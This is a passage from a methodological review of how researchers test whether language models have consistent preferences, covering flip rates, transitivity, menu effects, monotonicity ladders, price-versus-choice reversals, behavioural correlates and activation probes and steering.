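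Anthropic asked models each welfare trade-off question 30 times, with different wordings and orders, and calculated a *flip rate*, the percentage of trials in which a model departed from its majority answer. Mythos Preview's flip rate was 8%, and every model's was below 24%. Answering at random would give a flip rate of about 43% rather than 50%, because 30 random answers rarely split evenly and only the smaller group counts as flips.

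An average flip rate of 8% could mean that every choice flips 8% of the time, or that a fifth of the choices flip 40% of the time and the rest never flip. In the second case, the evaluator should look at what the unstable choices have in common.

Another useful check is to offer the system two identical options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios with the same expected return and risk. An unbiased model would split its choices evenly, but nine of the 12 put more than 95% of the probability, on average, on one of the two. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. In a one-feature test, though, the same bias could hide a small preference.

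### Transitivity

Transitivity fails when choices form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When it had to choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice, the model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

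The three pairwise comparisons in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. A random chooser therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

The baseline changes if a study leaves some triples out. Buchanan and Foster scored a triple only if the first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The third answer then either completes the order or creates a cycle, so a random chooser fails half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, which is a failure rate of 14.3% against a baseline of 50%. If the labels A, B and C were assigned at random, this would mean that about 5% of all triples were cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of judgements about long answers, also excludes some triples, so its violation rates for model judges (4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5) shouldn't be compared with a baseline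 of a quarter either.

Indifference produces cycles too. If three tasks are equally attractive, chance decides each majority, and about a quarter of such triples will form cycles however many trials the experimenter runs. So before calling a cycle a contradiction, the experimenter should check that each majority in it is larger than chance would produce. Reporting close and distant options separately also helps. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses triples chosen to have different gaps between the options. The AI models in one triple had leaderboard win rates of 51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7%, while in another the last two were almost level, at 26.5% and 25.6%.

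Researchers have to look for cycles in the raw choices, because fitted Bradley–Terry scores can't represent one, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out.

### Where cycles come from

Chawla and colleagues argue that noise around a single ranking can't explain the inconsistencies they found. They tested for a stricter condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the models violated the condition more than a single noisy ranking would predict. This excess remained when they looked only at answers to one prompt in one order.

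This test assumes that every option is equally noisy. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 in a Thurstonian model, with variances of 15, 1 and 1. B beats C 76% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time, which violates the condition even though the options have a single ranking. A violation therefore counts against Bradley–Terry models but not necessarily against the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each option its own variance. A cycle like the one with the athlete counts against both.

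Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings. If it uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A in two-thirds of trials each, even though every individual choice follows a consistent ranking.

A model whose choices fit several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among 50 US cities, while the dominant one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors correlated across comparisons.

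A cycle can also come from a definite rule about features. Suppose a system prefers harder tasks but ignores a difference of one point in difficulty, and in that case picks the more politely worded request:

| Task | Difficulty | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Warm |
| B | 6 | Neutral |
| C | 7 | Curt |

The system picks A over B and B over C because of wording, but picks C over A because of difficulty. An evaluator who dismissed this cycle as noise would miss the rule that produced it.

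### Independence from added options

The next check is whether a third option affects the choice between options A and B. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) gives the standard condition, which follows from Luce's choice axiom, that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B doesn't depend on what else is available.

People often violate this condition, sometimes for good reason. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. The condition requires driving and the red bus to stay equally popular. If the two buses are also equally popular, each option would get a third of the commuters. But half will probably still drive, and the rest will divide between the buses.

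A weaker condition is that adding an option should not make the system switch from one of the original options to the other. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation for a software package, reports a clear failure. When GPT-4o-mini was screening a job applicant, it chose a phone interview over putting the application on hold. When "auto-reject" was added as a third option, it chose the hold. A system choosing at random would switch this way a third of the time.

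PrefGraph ran the test on five kinds of office work. For each case, GPT-4o-mini chose from 15 menus, made up of all ten pairs of five possible actions and five sets of three. All 15 choices fitted a single ranking in 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the kind of work, whereas random choices would do so about once in 2,000 attempts. The model rarely changed its answer when a menu was repeated. Even with some randomness switched on, only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers over 20 trials, so a model can answer the same menu consistently and still contradict itself across menus.

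PrefGraph attributes the job-screening reversals to the *compromise effect*, a tendency to pick the middle option. If so, the model may be following a consistent rule about a feature that depends on the menu, as Polite Pauline does with the last fruit of its kind. The reversals may also occur because the "auto-reject" option suggests that the employer expects weak applicants. The order of the options could also explain them, since PrefGraph made only one call per menu at temperature 0 and so tested only one order.

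Swapping the order would not fully solve the last problem. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) warns that when there are three options, a judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content pulls every option's share towards a third. Suppose a system favours A over B by 80% to 20% when it judges by content, but picks a random position in 30% of trials. A then beats B by 71% to 29%, or odds of about 2.4. If the experimenter adds a third option so bad that it wins only by position, A gets 66% and B gets 24%, which raises the odds of A over B to 2.75 even though the system's view of A and B hasn't changed.

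Buchanan and Foster measured changes in the odds directly, by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Their index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the log-odds of choosing A over B. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same. It ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, a score that corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Such a change can take a win rate from 50% to 94%, but it only takes one of 99.9% down to 98.5%. This fits their conclusion that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable while the strength is not.

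The ranking of the models on this index is hard to interpret, because the index favours models whose choices depend only weakly on the options. A coin toss would get a perfect score, since its odds are even whatever the options are. Among the seven open-weight models, those that responded more strongly to differences in value scored lower, with Gemma 2 the only exception. Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest response and Gemma 4 31B the strongest. Dividing $D$ by the strength of the response, or counting how often the model switches between A and B, would give a fairer comparison.

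### Monotonicity

A preference is monotonic if adding more of a favoured feature never makes an option less likely to be chosen. The simplest test is to offer a choice between two versions of an option, one with more of the feature than the other. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models passed this test every time when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. A random chooser would pass half the time.

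*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a more demanding test. If a system prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. A system's preferences form a cycle if it prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+.

The test used the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, except those with no property that could vary by degrees, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a "ladder" of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Human reviewers flagged 35 of the 146 ladders for revision.

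GPT-5.5 then audited the ladders in three ways:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. Ladders passed if it picked the higher step at least 95% of the time, and 123 did.
- It judged ten times whether each step up changed only the intended property. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues dropped only the clear failures.
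- It put the seven shuffled statements in order. Ladders passed if the order was exactly right, and 109 did.

One hundred ladders passed all three tests, 29 of them about US politics. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, using 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. For each model, this gave 3,000 curves showing how the win rate against one statement changed over a ladder's seven steps. A curve counts as strictly monotonic if it never falls.

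Across 16 configurations (some models appeared both with and without reasoning), an average of 59.5% of curves were strictly monotonic. The share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training after pretraining, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of language models' values.

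The table shows the models they tested both ways. A "rising trend" is a statistically significant tendency for the win rate to increase with each step.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Rising trend, without reasoning | Rising trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
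| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

### Passing without a preference

With 20 independent trials at each step, about 0.2% of the curves from a system that answered at random would never fall, so even 10.1% is far above chance. But a system that ignores the ladder can score 100% by always picking the comparison statement, because the win rate is then zero at every step and the curve stays flat.

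This matters for the top of the table because Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's average curves as notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a rising trend. So at least 22% of its curves passed without a detectable response to the ladder. Its high score may partly reflect comparison statements that rank far above or far below everything on the ladder in its preferences.

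The same problem affects the result on reasoning. Reasoning increased strict monotonicity in five of the six models, by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, but the share of curves with a rising trend fell in all six. Some of the improvement could therefore come from flatter curves. Evaluators could avoid this by choosing comparison statements that win about half the time against the middle step, or by scoring only curves whose first and last points differ.

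### Failing without a contradiction

A single small dip makes a curve fail. Suppose a system's true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%. With 20 independent trials at each, the step with the 55% rate will win less often than the other in about a third of experiments. Most curves have six pairs of neighbouring steps where this can happen.

Ajayi and colleagues ran their trials at temperature 0, so repeats of a prompt are far from independent. This reduces random dips but can exaggerate small differences, because a slight shift in a model's leaning can reverse all ten answers for one order of the options and move the win rate by 50 percentage points. The tests for a rising trend treat the 20 trials as independent, so they overstate the evidence for a trend.

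A dip also does not always mean that the system prefers B to A+. If the win rate against B falls from 95% to 90%, the system favours the ladder statement at both steps. Counting only curves that fall from clearly above 50% to clearly below it would come closer to measuring the cycle that Ajayi and colleagues describe.

How consistent a model appears can depend heavily on the measure. GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest strict monotonicity, but 87.4% of its curves had a rising trend, more than for most models. It was also the only model that the researchers scored from the probabilities of its answers. If they didn't round those probabilities, dips too small to show up in 20 trials could have made its curves fail the strict test.

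Ajayi and colleagues anticipate the objection that their test is too strict. For each curve, they also found the closest curve that only rises or only falls. These accounted for 93.2% of the variation in the win rates on average, and 77.2% of curves had a rising trend, where chance would give about 5%. They take this as evidence that the models respond to the ladders but fail to put the steps in a consistent order. The closeness of the fit also suggests that many of the failures are small, which makes "incoherent" a strong word for them. (The 93.2% gives full credit to a curve that falls all the way, so it can't show that the models respond in the right direction.)

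### Is the ladder at fault?

The ladder could also cause a reversal. One language model wrote the statements and another carried out all three audits, so the audits could have missed a bias that the two models share. At most nine of the final 100 ladders clearly passed the check for unintended changes.

The 97.3% agreement within ladders answers part of this objection well. The tested models themselves preferred the higher steps, so the reversals aren't just disagreements with GPT-5.5 about which outcome is better. But a direct comparison makes the intended difference obvious, so a model may pick the version the experimenter means to be better. The agreement also doesn't rule out a second feature that changes along the ladder and matters more when the steps are compared with some statements than with others.

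Such a reversal would mean that a feature's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. For example, in a ladder of increasingly luxurious houses, luxury could make a house more attractive against most alternatives but less attractive against "Global carbon emissions fall", which draws attention to the energy the house uses. No single ranking can represent this, so Ajayi and colleagues are right to count it as a failure of transitivity. It is still a stable pattern that an evaluator could learn to predict.

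The location of the dips can help separate these explanations. If a curve dips at the fifth step against nearly every comparison statement, something is probably wrong with that step. If it dips only against statements about the climate, and still does after rewording, an interaction is likely. Dips that move when the experimenter rewords the statements are probably noise.

Strict monotonicity was much lower for personal freedom and religion than for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that generic noise would be spread evenly over subjects, and they suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the final set had three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion, and four on life and species, so a few badly written steps could account for much of the difference.

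### Predicting held-out choices

The most demanding check is to predict choices that the evaluator held out when fitting the preferences. Guessing gets half of two-way choices right, but the proper baseline is often higher.

Ajayi and colleagues fitted their predictions to 80% of the pairs of steps and comparison statements. They measured accuracy by how often the predicted probability of picking the ladder statement was higher for a trial in which the system picked it than for one in which it didn't. Accuracy averaged 91.8%. When they shuffled the step numbers and refitted, it was 66.4%, still well above the 50% expected by chance because some comparison statements are easier to beat than others. The real step numbers predicted choices significantly better than shuffled ones for about 95% of the combinations of ladder and model. This is good evidence that the models' choices depend on the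 ladders, even where the curves dip.

Chawla and colleagues compared explanations by how well they predicted held-out choices. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, and in most cases a mixture of rankings predicted those pairs as well as or better than a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. DeepSeek-R1's answers about Denver show how a single ranking can fail, because one score can't put the city near the top in some comparisons and near the bottom in others.

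How much a good prediction proves depends on which choices the evaluator holds out. Predicting more trials of the same pair requires only repeatable answers. Predicting new pairs of familiar options, as in both of these studies, requires scores that carry over from one comparison to another. Predicting choices between new options is harder, because those options have no scores yet and the evaluator has to work from their features. For that reason, it is the most useful test for finding out what a preference tracks.

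### Does consistency grow with scale?

Ajayi and colleagues found that strict monotonicity did not improve steadily with model size. In the GPT-5.4 family, it rose from Nano to Mini but was lower in the full model, both with and without reasoning. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full model without it (58.2% against 41.3%). Flat curves can't fully explain the drop from Mini to the full model, because held-out prediction accuracy also peaked at Mini in both settings.

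This can be reconciled with Mazeika and colleagues' finding of fewer cycles and better-fitting utility models at larger scales, because the two studies measure different things. A random trio from *Utility Engineering* might contain a kayak, a tax cut and an asteroid impact, which a model can order with only a rough estimate of their value. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together, so a small change in how the model interprets the sentence can change their order. Larger models could become better at ordering widely separated outcomes without becoming better at ordering neighbouring steps.

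The evidence against an effect of scale is also weak. It comes mainly from one family of three models, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. They speculate that this training may make the smaller models more coherent. Their results are a good reason not to assume that larger models have more consistent preferences, but they don't refute the finding about cycles.

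### Consistency does not identify the feature

Suppose a system always picks the option with the longer description. It gives the same answer on every repetition, whichever option is listed first. Its choices are transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Adding a third option doesn't change which of the first two is longer, and adding text never makes an option less attractive. A utility model fitted to enough of its choices will predict nearly all the rest.

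Consistent choices don't show that a system's preferences depend on what the descriptions say. If harder tasks have longer descriptions, a system that always picks the longer description could appear to have a perfectly consistent preference for difficulty. PrefGraph similarly warns that a model can get a perfect score on the paper's own test by always picking the same wrong answer.

High scores are also easier to get when a test has few chances to fail. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of how consistently it divided budgets between goods, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the test used relatively few budgets, each covering only two goods.

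To find out whether the system is tracking length, the evaluator has to change the options, for example by rewriting a ladder so that every second step is shorter than the one below it. The win rates will then zigzag if the system picks the longer description, and keep rising if it tracks the intended property.

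## Comparing choices with prices, stated reasons, behaviour and internal representations

A system that always picks the longer description passes every consistency check because each check is another choice between descriptions. The experimenter might expose this reliance on length by asking what each option is worth, observing how the system behaves when nobody has asked about its preferences, or examining its internal activity.

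Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than consistency within one, because methods with different faults are less likely to give the same wrong answer. Suppose two methods are each right 80% of the time about which of two options a system prefers. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If half of each method's errors come from a shared fault, that figure falls to 86%. If all their errors come from shared faults, it is 80%, the same as for one method alone.

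An option's position can't affect its price if the system prices one option at a time. So if prices and choices agree, position bias is unlikely to be the reason. But a longer description could both raise an option's price and make the system more likely to choose it. Similarly, a system that has learned to give respectable answers may do so whether it is filling in a questionnaire, choosing between options or giving advice.

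### Preference reversals

Anyone who prefers A to B should also put a higher price on A. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often break this rule with gambles. For example, someone might choose an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40, but demand more money to give up the second gamble than the first.

A common explanation is that the form of the question changes how much each feature counts. Naming a price in dollars draws attention to the payoff, which is also in dollars, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Suppose the appeal of a gamble with probability $p$ and payoff $x$ is $p^a x^b$. The two gambles above pay the same on average, so they tie when $a = b$. The gamble with the likelier win ranks higher when $a > b$, and the one with the bigger payoff ranks higher when $b > a$, so a small change in the weights can reverse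 the order.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experimenter wrote 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer option and a riskier one that paid more. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two, named a selling price for the safer gamble, and named one for the riskier gamble. It answered each question ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest.

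Let $c$ be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble, and $v$ the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble got the higher price, counting ties as half. If someone picks one choice and one price comparison at random, the probability that they disagree is

$$c(1-v) + (1-c)v.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $v = 0.35$, this is 0.59. The average across the four models was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest.

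These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a system that answered at random would score 50%. The experimenter therefore also calculated $|c - v|$, the smallest rate of disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. Noise can raise this measure too, but both averages are well above the roughly 16% that ten random answers to each question would give.

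The direction of the disagreements is even better evidence that choices and prices don't follow the same ranking. If they differed only by noise, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. At the lowest reasoning setting, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of comparisons, and did the opposite in 9.5%. At the highest setting, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. More reasoning reduced the disagreements in every model but didn't eliminate them.

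In eight other pairs, where one gamble was clearly better than the other, the models' choices and prices rarely disagreed, so the reversal wasn't simply a result of being bad at comparing gambles. But the models may have learned it from the many published examples, so the test would be worth repeating with gambles that look nothing like the originals.

An evaluator who used only choices would conclude that the chance of winning matters more to these models than the payoff, and one who used only prices would conclude the opposite.

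### Do the prices add up?

The prices a model gives can also conflict with one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's wishes and asked how much that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The study therefore tests how consistently models judge someone else's preferences, rather than what the models themselves prefer.

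The models answered two kinds of question. One asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other presented two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If the user values items A and B at $U_A$ and $U_B$, and their listed prices are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer to the second question should be

$$(U_B - p_B) - (U_A - p_A).$$

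Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B, and the airline lists them at $300 and $350. Flight A would leave the user $100 better off and flight B $150, so B's price could rise by $50 before the two were equally good value. If the model's answer is $20 when asked directly how much B's price could rise before that point, its prices are inconsistent.

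Ford and colleagues also tested a stricter version of transitivity, in which the amounts have to add up. If B could cost $50 more than A, and C could cost $30 more than B, then C should be able to cost $80 more than A.

They asked each question 15 times and counted a comparison as a failure if the difference was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce failures in about 5% of comparisons. In the last column, the direct answer and the separate prices clearly favour opposite offers.

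| Model | Direct answer differs from the sum of two steps | Direct answer differs from the separate prices | The two favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

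The models' willingness to pay often failed the stricter version of transitivity, but the direction of their preferences was much more consistent. The direct answer and the sum of the steps clearly favoured opposite offers in at most 4 of 96 comparisons, and never in three of the models.

Qwen had the fewest failures, but it may not be the most consistent model. When Ford and colleagues fitted one set of values to all of its answers about hotels, the typical error was 45% of the listed price, the largest of any model. Qwen may have had few failures because its answers vary so much between runs that few of the differences reach significance.

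A smaller test used four changes, each in a single feature, and divided them into more and more steps. For every model, the sum of its answers for the steps was further from its answer for the whole change with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. Rounding may be part of the reason, since a model that rounds each step up by $5 will add $80 over 16 steps. An experimenter who wants to know the value of a large change in a feature should therefore ask about the whole change.

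These results show that an evaluator can't subtract one stated price from another and assume that the result is the price the model would give for the difference. They don't show that models are worse than people at naming prices. People's stated prices also depend on how the question is framed, and Ford and colleagues had no human participants for comparison. They also used only one wording for each kind of question.

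### Stated principles

A system's general principles may also conflict with its choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. Between the two, the probability that a model would favour a given principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because, on average, 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

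The size of these gaps is uncertain because noise increases absolute differences on average. If a model favoured a principle half the time in both settings, ten answers in each setting would still give an average gap of about 0.18.

Some of the gaps may also come from asking two different questions. In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to steer a car into one person to save five, but refused to steer it into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation from the principle. But the general question was only about sacrificing one person, and someone could accept that and reject sacrificing two.

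In another case, GPT-4.1 said that people put looks above money when choosing a partner. When it played an attractive man called Peter, it preferred a very attractive woman who earned $70,000 to an average-looking one who earned $90,000. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose between men with the same two profiles and preferred the higher earner. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

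This is good evidence against the explanation, at least for this pair of prompts, because compatibility would have favoured the same profile for Peter. It is weaker evidence that the model broke a principle, because the model could be treating Kate as an exception to a general rule that people put looks first.

### Ratings, choices and free text

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, avoided part of this problem by using the same situations for every method. They presented 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts about deploying AI, to 35 configurations of open-weight models (each a model with fixed settings). Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own response without seeing the options.

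Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the higher-rated response, and did so in each of the four collections of situations. The median configuration chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 also met the researchers' requirements for coverage and statistical significance. Ratings therefore predict choices, but far from perfectly, partly because of ties. A model that gives two responses the same rating on a six-point scale may still slightly prefer one of them.

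The written answers agreed less with the ratings and choices than those two did with each other. Chetvergov and colleagues used language models to score every response on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and benevolence, then compared the resulting rankings of values. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and written answers, and 0.50 between choices and written answers.

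In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between pairs of responses, it picked a different response in all eight comparisons where that response appeared. GLM-4.7's own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

The scoring of the written answers may be at fault. One scoring method found no values in 47% of them, while another found several values in 96%. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which values a text expressed. No configuration had enough scored answers in all four collections to meet the researchers' requirements. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support a single set of values behind all three methods, though it doesn't rule one out.

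Chetvergov and colleagues also offered each configuration a choice between its own earlier answer and the prepared responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own. The median configuration chose its own answer, whichever option came first, in somewhere between 79% and 90% of comparisons.

A model may choose its own written answer over prepared ones for reasons that have little to do with values, even though the choice looks like strong agreement between what it writes and what it chooses. Its own answer may be more detailed or closer to its usual style. It can also propose a compromise, while the prepared answers may force a choice between two sides of a dilemma. Including another model's free answer among the options would help separate these explanations.

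### Advice, refusals and effort

A system's behaviour is harder to explain as a product of the question when nobody has asked about its preferences. Slama and colleagues tested five unnamed frontier models from two companies. They had each model choose between entities in pairs, drawn from a list of 72 that could receive donations, and separately rank 36 of them. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. Then, in new conversations that did not tell the models to act on their preferences, they measured the models' donation advice, refusals and task performance.

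| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | All five models favoured the entities they preferred (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | Same result in all five models (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | All five refused more often when they liked the entities less (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to earn a donation | Two models did slightly better for preferred entities, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect |
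| Completing longer tasks with tools to earn a donation | No detectable effect in any model |

The results for advice are the least surprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. A model that judged only each entity's worthiness would answer both the same way. The pairwise advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

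Refusals are further from the original question, but controversy is a possible confound, because a controversial organisation might both rank low and make a model reluctant to advise anyone about it. Consistent with this, three of the models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 1% to 2% for the most-preferred quarter. Comparing equally controversial entities would be a fairer test.

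Effort is the measure furthest from the original question, and it shows the weakest evidence of an effect. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy on the reading questions rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred ones, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. During the same task, one model refused more often when the donation would go to an entity it preferred less, another refused less often, a third showed no clear pattern, and the other two never refused.

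An effect this small could easily have gone undetected in the longer tasks. Slama and colleagues used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, with five attempts per task for each entity. The 53 general-assistant tasks therefore gave 1,325 attempts in each group. If the attempts were independent and about half of them succeeded, the margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points. For the 16 cybersecurity tasks, it would be about ±7.

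The weak results for effort fit Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models produce no better writing for the outcomes they rank highest. But these results don't show that the original rankings were wrong. Developers train models to help users whatever the task, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may override any preference about who benefits. If so, measuring performance is a poor way to detect such preferences, although it is the right way to find out whether they affect a user's results.

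### Reading preferences inside the model

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* predicts something from these numbers by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat{\mu} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the activations, and $\hat{\mu}$ is an option's predicted score. The researcher finds the weights by fitting the formula to options whose scores are known from the model's choices.

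In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes of this kind to predict the scores of outcomes. The probes worked poorly in small models and much better in large ones, which suggests that large models encode something closely related to the scores. But activations also encode an option's topic, length and harmfulness, so if a model dislikes harmful tasks, a probe could predict its choices just by detecting harm.

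*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* tests for this by training a second probe on the activations of a separate model that only encodes text. On tasks left out of training, the main probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics absent from its training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The text-only probe did worse on both models.

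The researchers then changed Gemma's preferences without changing the tasks, by telling it to play an evil character. When Gemma was in its normal role, the main probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones. When Gemma played the evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 higher. The text-only probe still scored harmful tasks lower, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01, so some of the shift may come from the wording of the conversation. Even so, a probe that only detected harm should have kept scoring harmful tasks lower.

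Anthropic looked for correlations between Claude models' preferences and internal activity related to emotions. Across four models, tasks with higher Elo ratings tended to produce more *arousal*, meaning activity linked to intense emotions (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43). The ratings correlated much less with how pleasant the emotions were (−0.14 to 0.22). In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the emotions most strongly linked to preferred tasks. Anthropic suggests that models are more engaged by the tasks they prefer, many of which involve hard problems or people in difficulty.

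The component Anthropic found in Mythos Preview for multi-part intellectual tasks is similar to the model's internal representations of "stimulated" and "inspired". It accounts for about 22% of the variation in the Elo ratings.

### From correlation to cause

A component that correlates with preference may have no effect on the choice. For example, it could detect that a task has several parts while the model chooses the task for another reason, such as its length. A probe may also be reading a decision the model has already made. Chetvergov and colleagues predicted choices slightly better from activations recorded after the model had begun to answer than from those recorded before (77% against 73% in the median chat model), as one would expect if the later activations contain the answer.

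Their probes also transferred badly. A choice probe trained on one collection of situations typically did worse on another than a baseline trained on shuffled labels. A probe can therefore predict choices well in situations like those it was trained on without detecting anything the model uses more generally.

To test whether an internal representation causes a choice, an experimenter can change the representation and see whether the choice changes. *Steering* does this by adding a chosen pattern, called a direction, to the model's activations as it processes the text, much like a one-feature test inside the model. The experimenter should also test a random direction of the same size for comparison, since any large disturbance could affect the answers.

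*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices with its internal representations. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud the elderly. An activity's Elo score, calculated from these choices, had a correlation of 0.71 with internal activation linked to "blissful" and −0.74 with activation linked to "hostile".

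They then steered half of the activities with one emotion at a time and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. A steered activity would then beat a previously equal one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions they tried, the effect of steering with an emotion correlated at 0.85 with that emotion's original correlation with preference. So in this model, the original correlations were a good guide to which emotions could change its choices.

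This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the pleasantness of emotions hardly mattered, but the two studies used different options. Many of the 64 activities were obviously good or bad, while most of Anthropic's 3,600 tasks were everyday requests. They also covered different models and measured emotions at different points in the text.

Steering had an even larger effect in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Adding the probe's direction to one task's description and subtracting it from the other's made Gemma choose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

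These results show that the representations can control choices, but not how much they normally contribute, because steering can produce patterns of activity that ordinary text never would. To measure their normal contribution, the experimenter would have to remove the normal activity and see how much the preference weakens.

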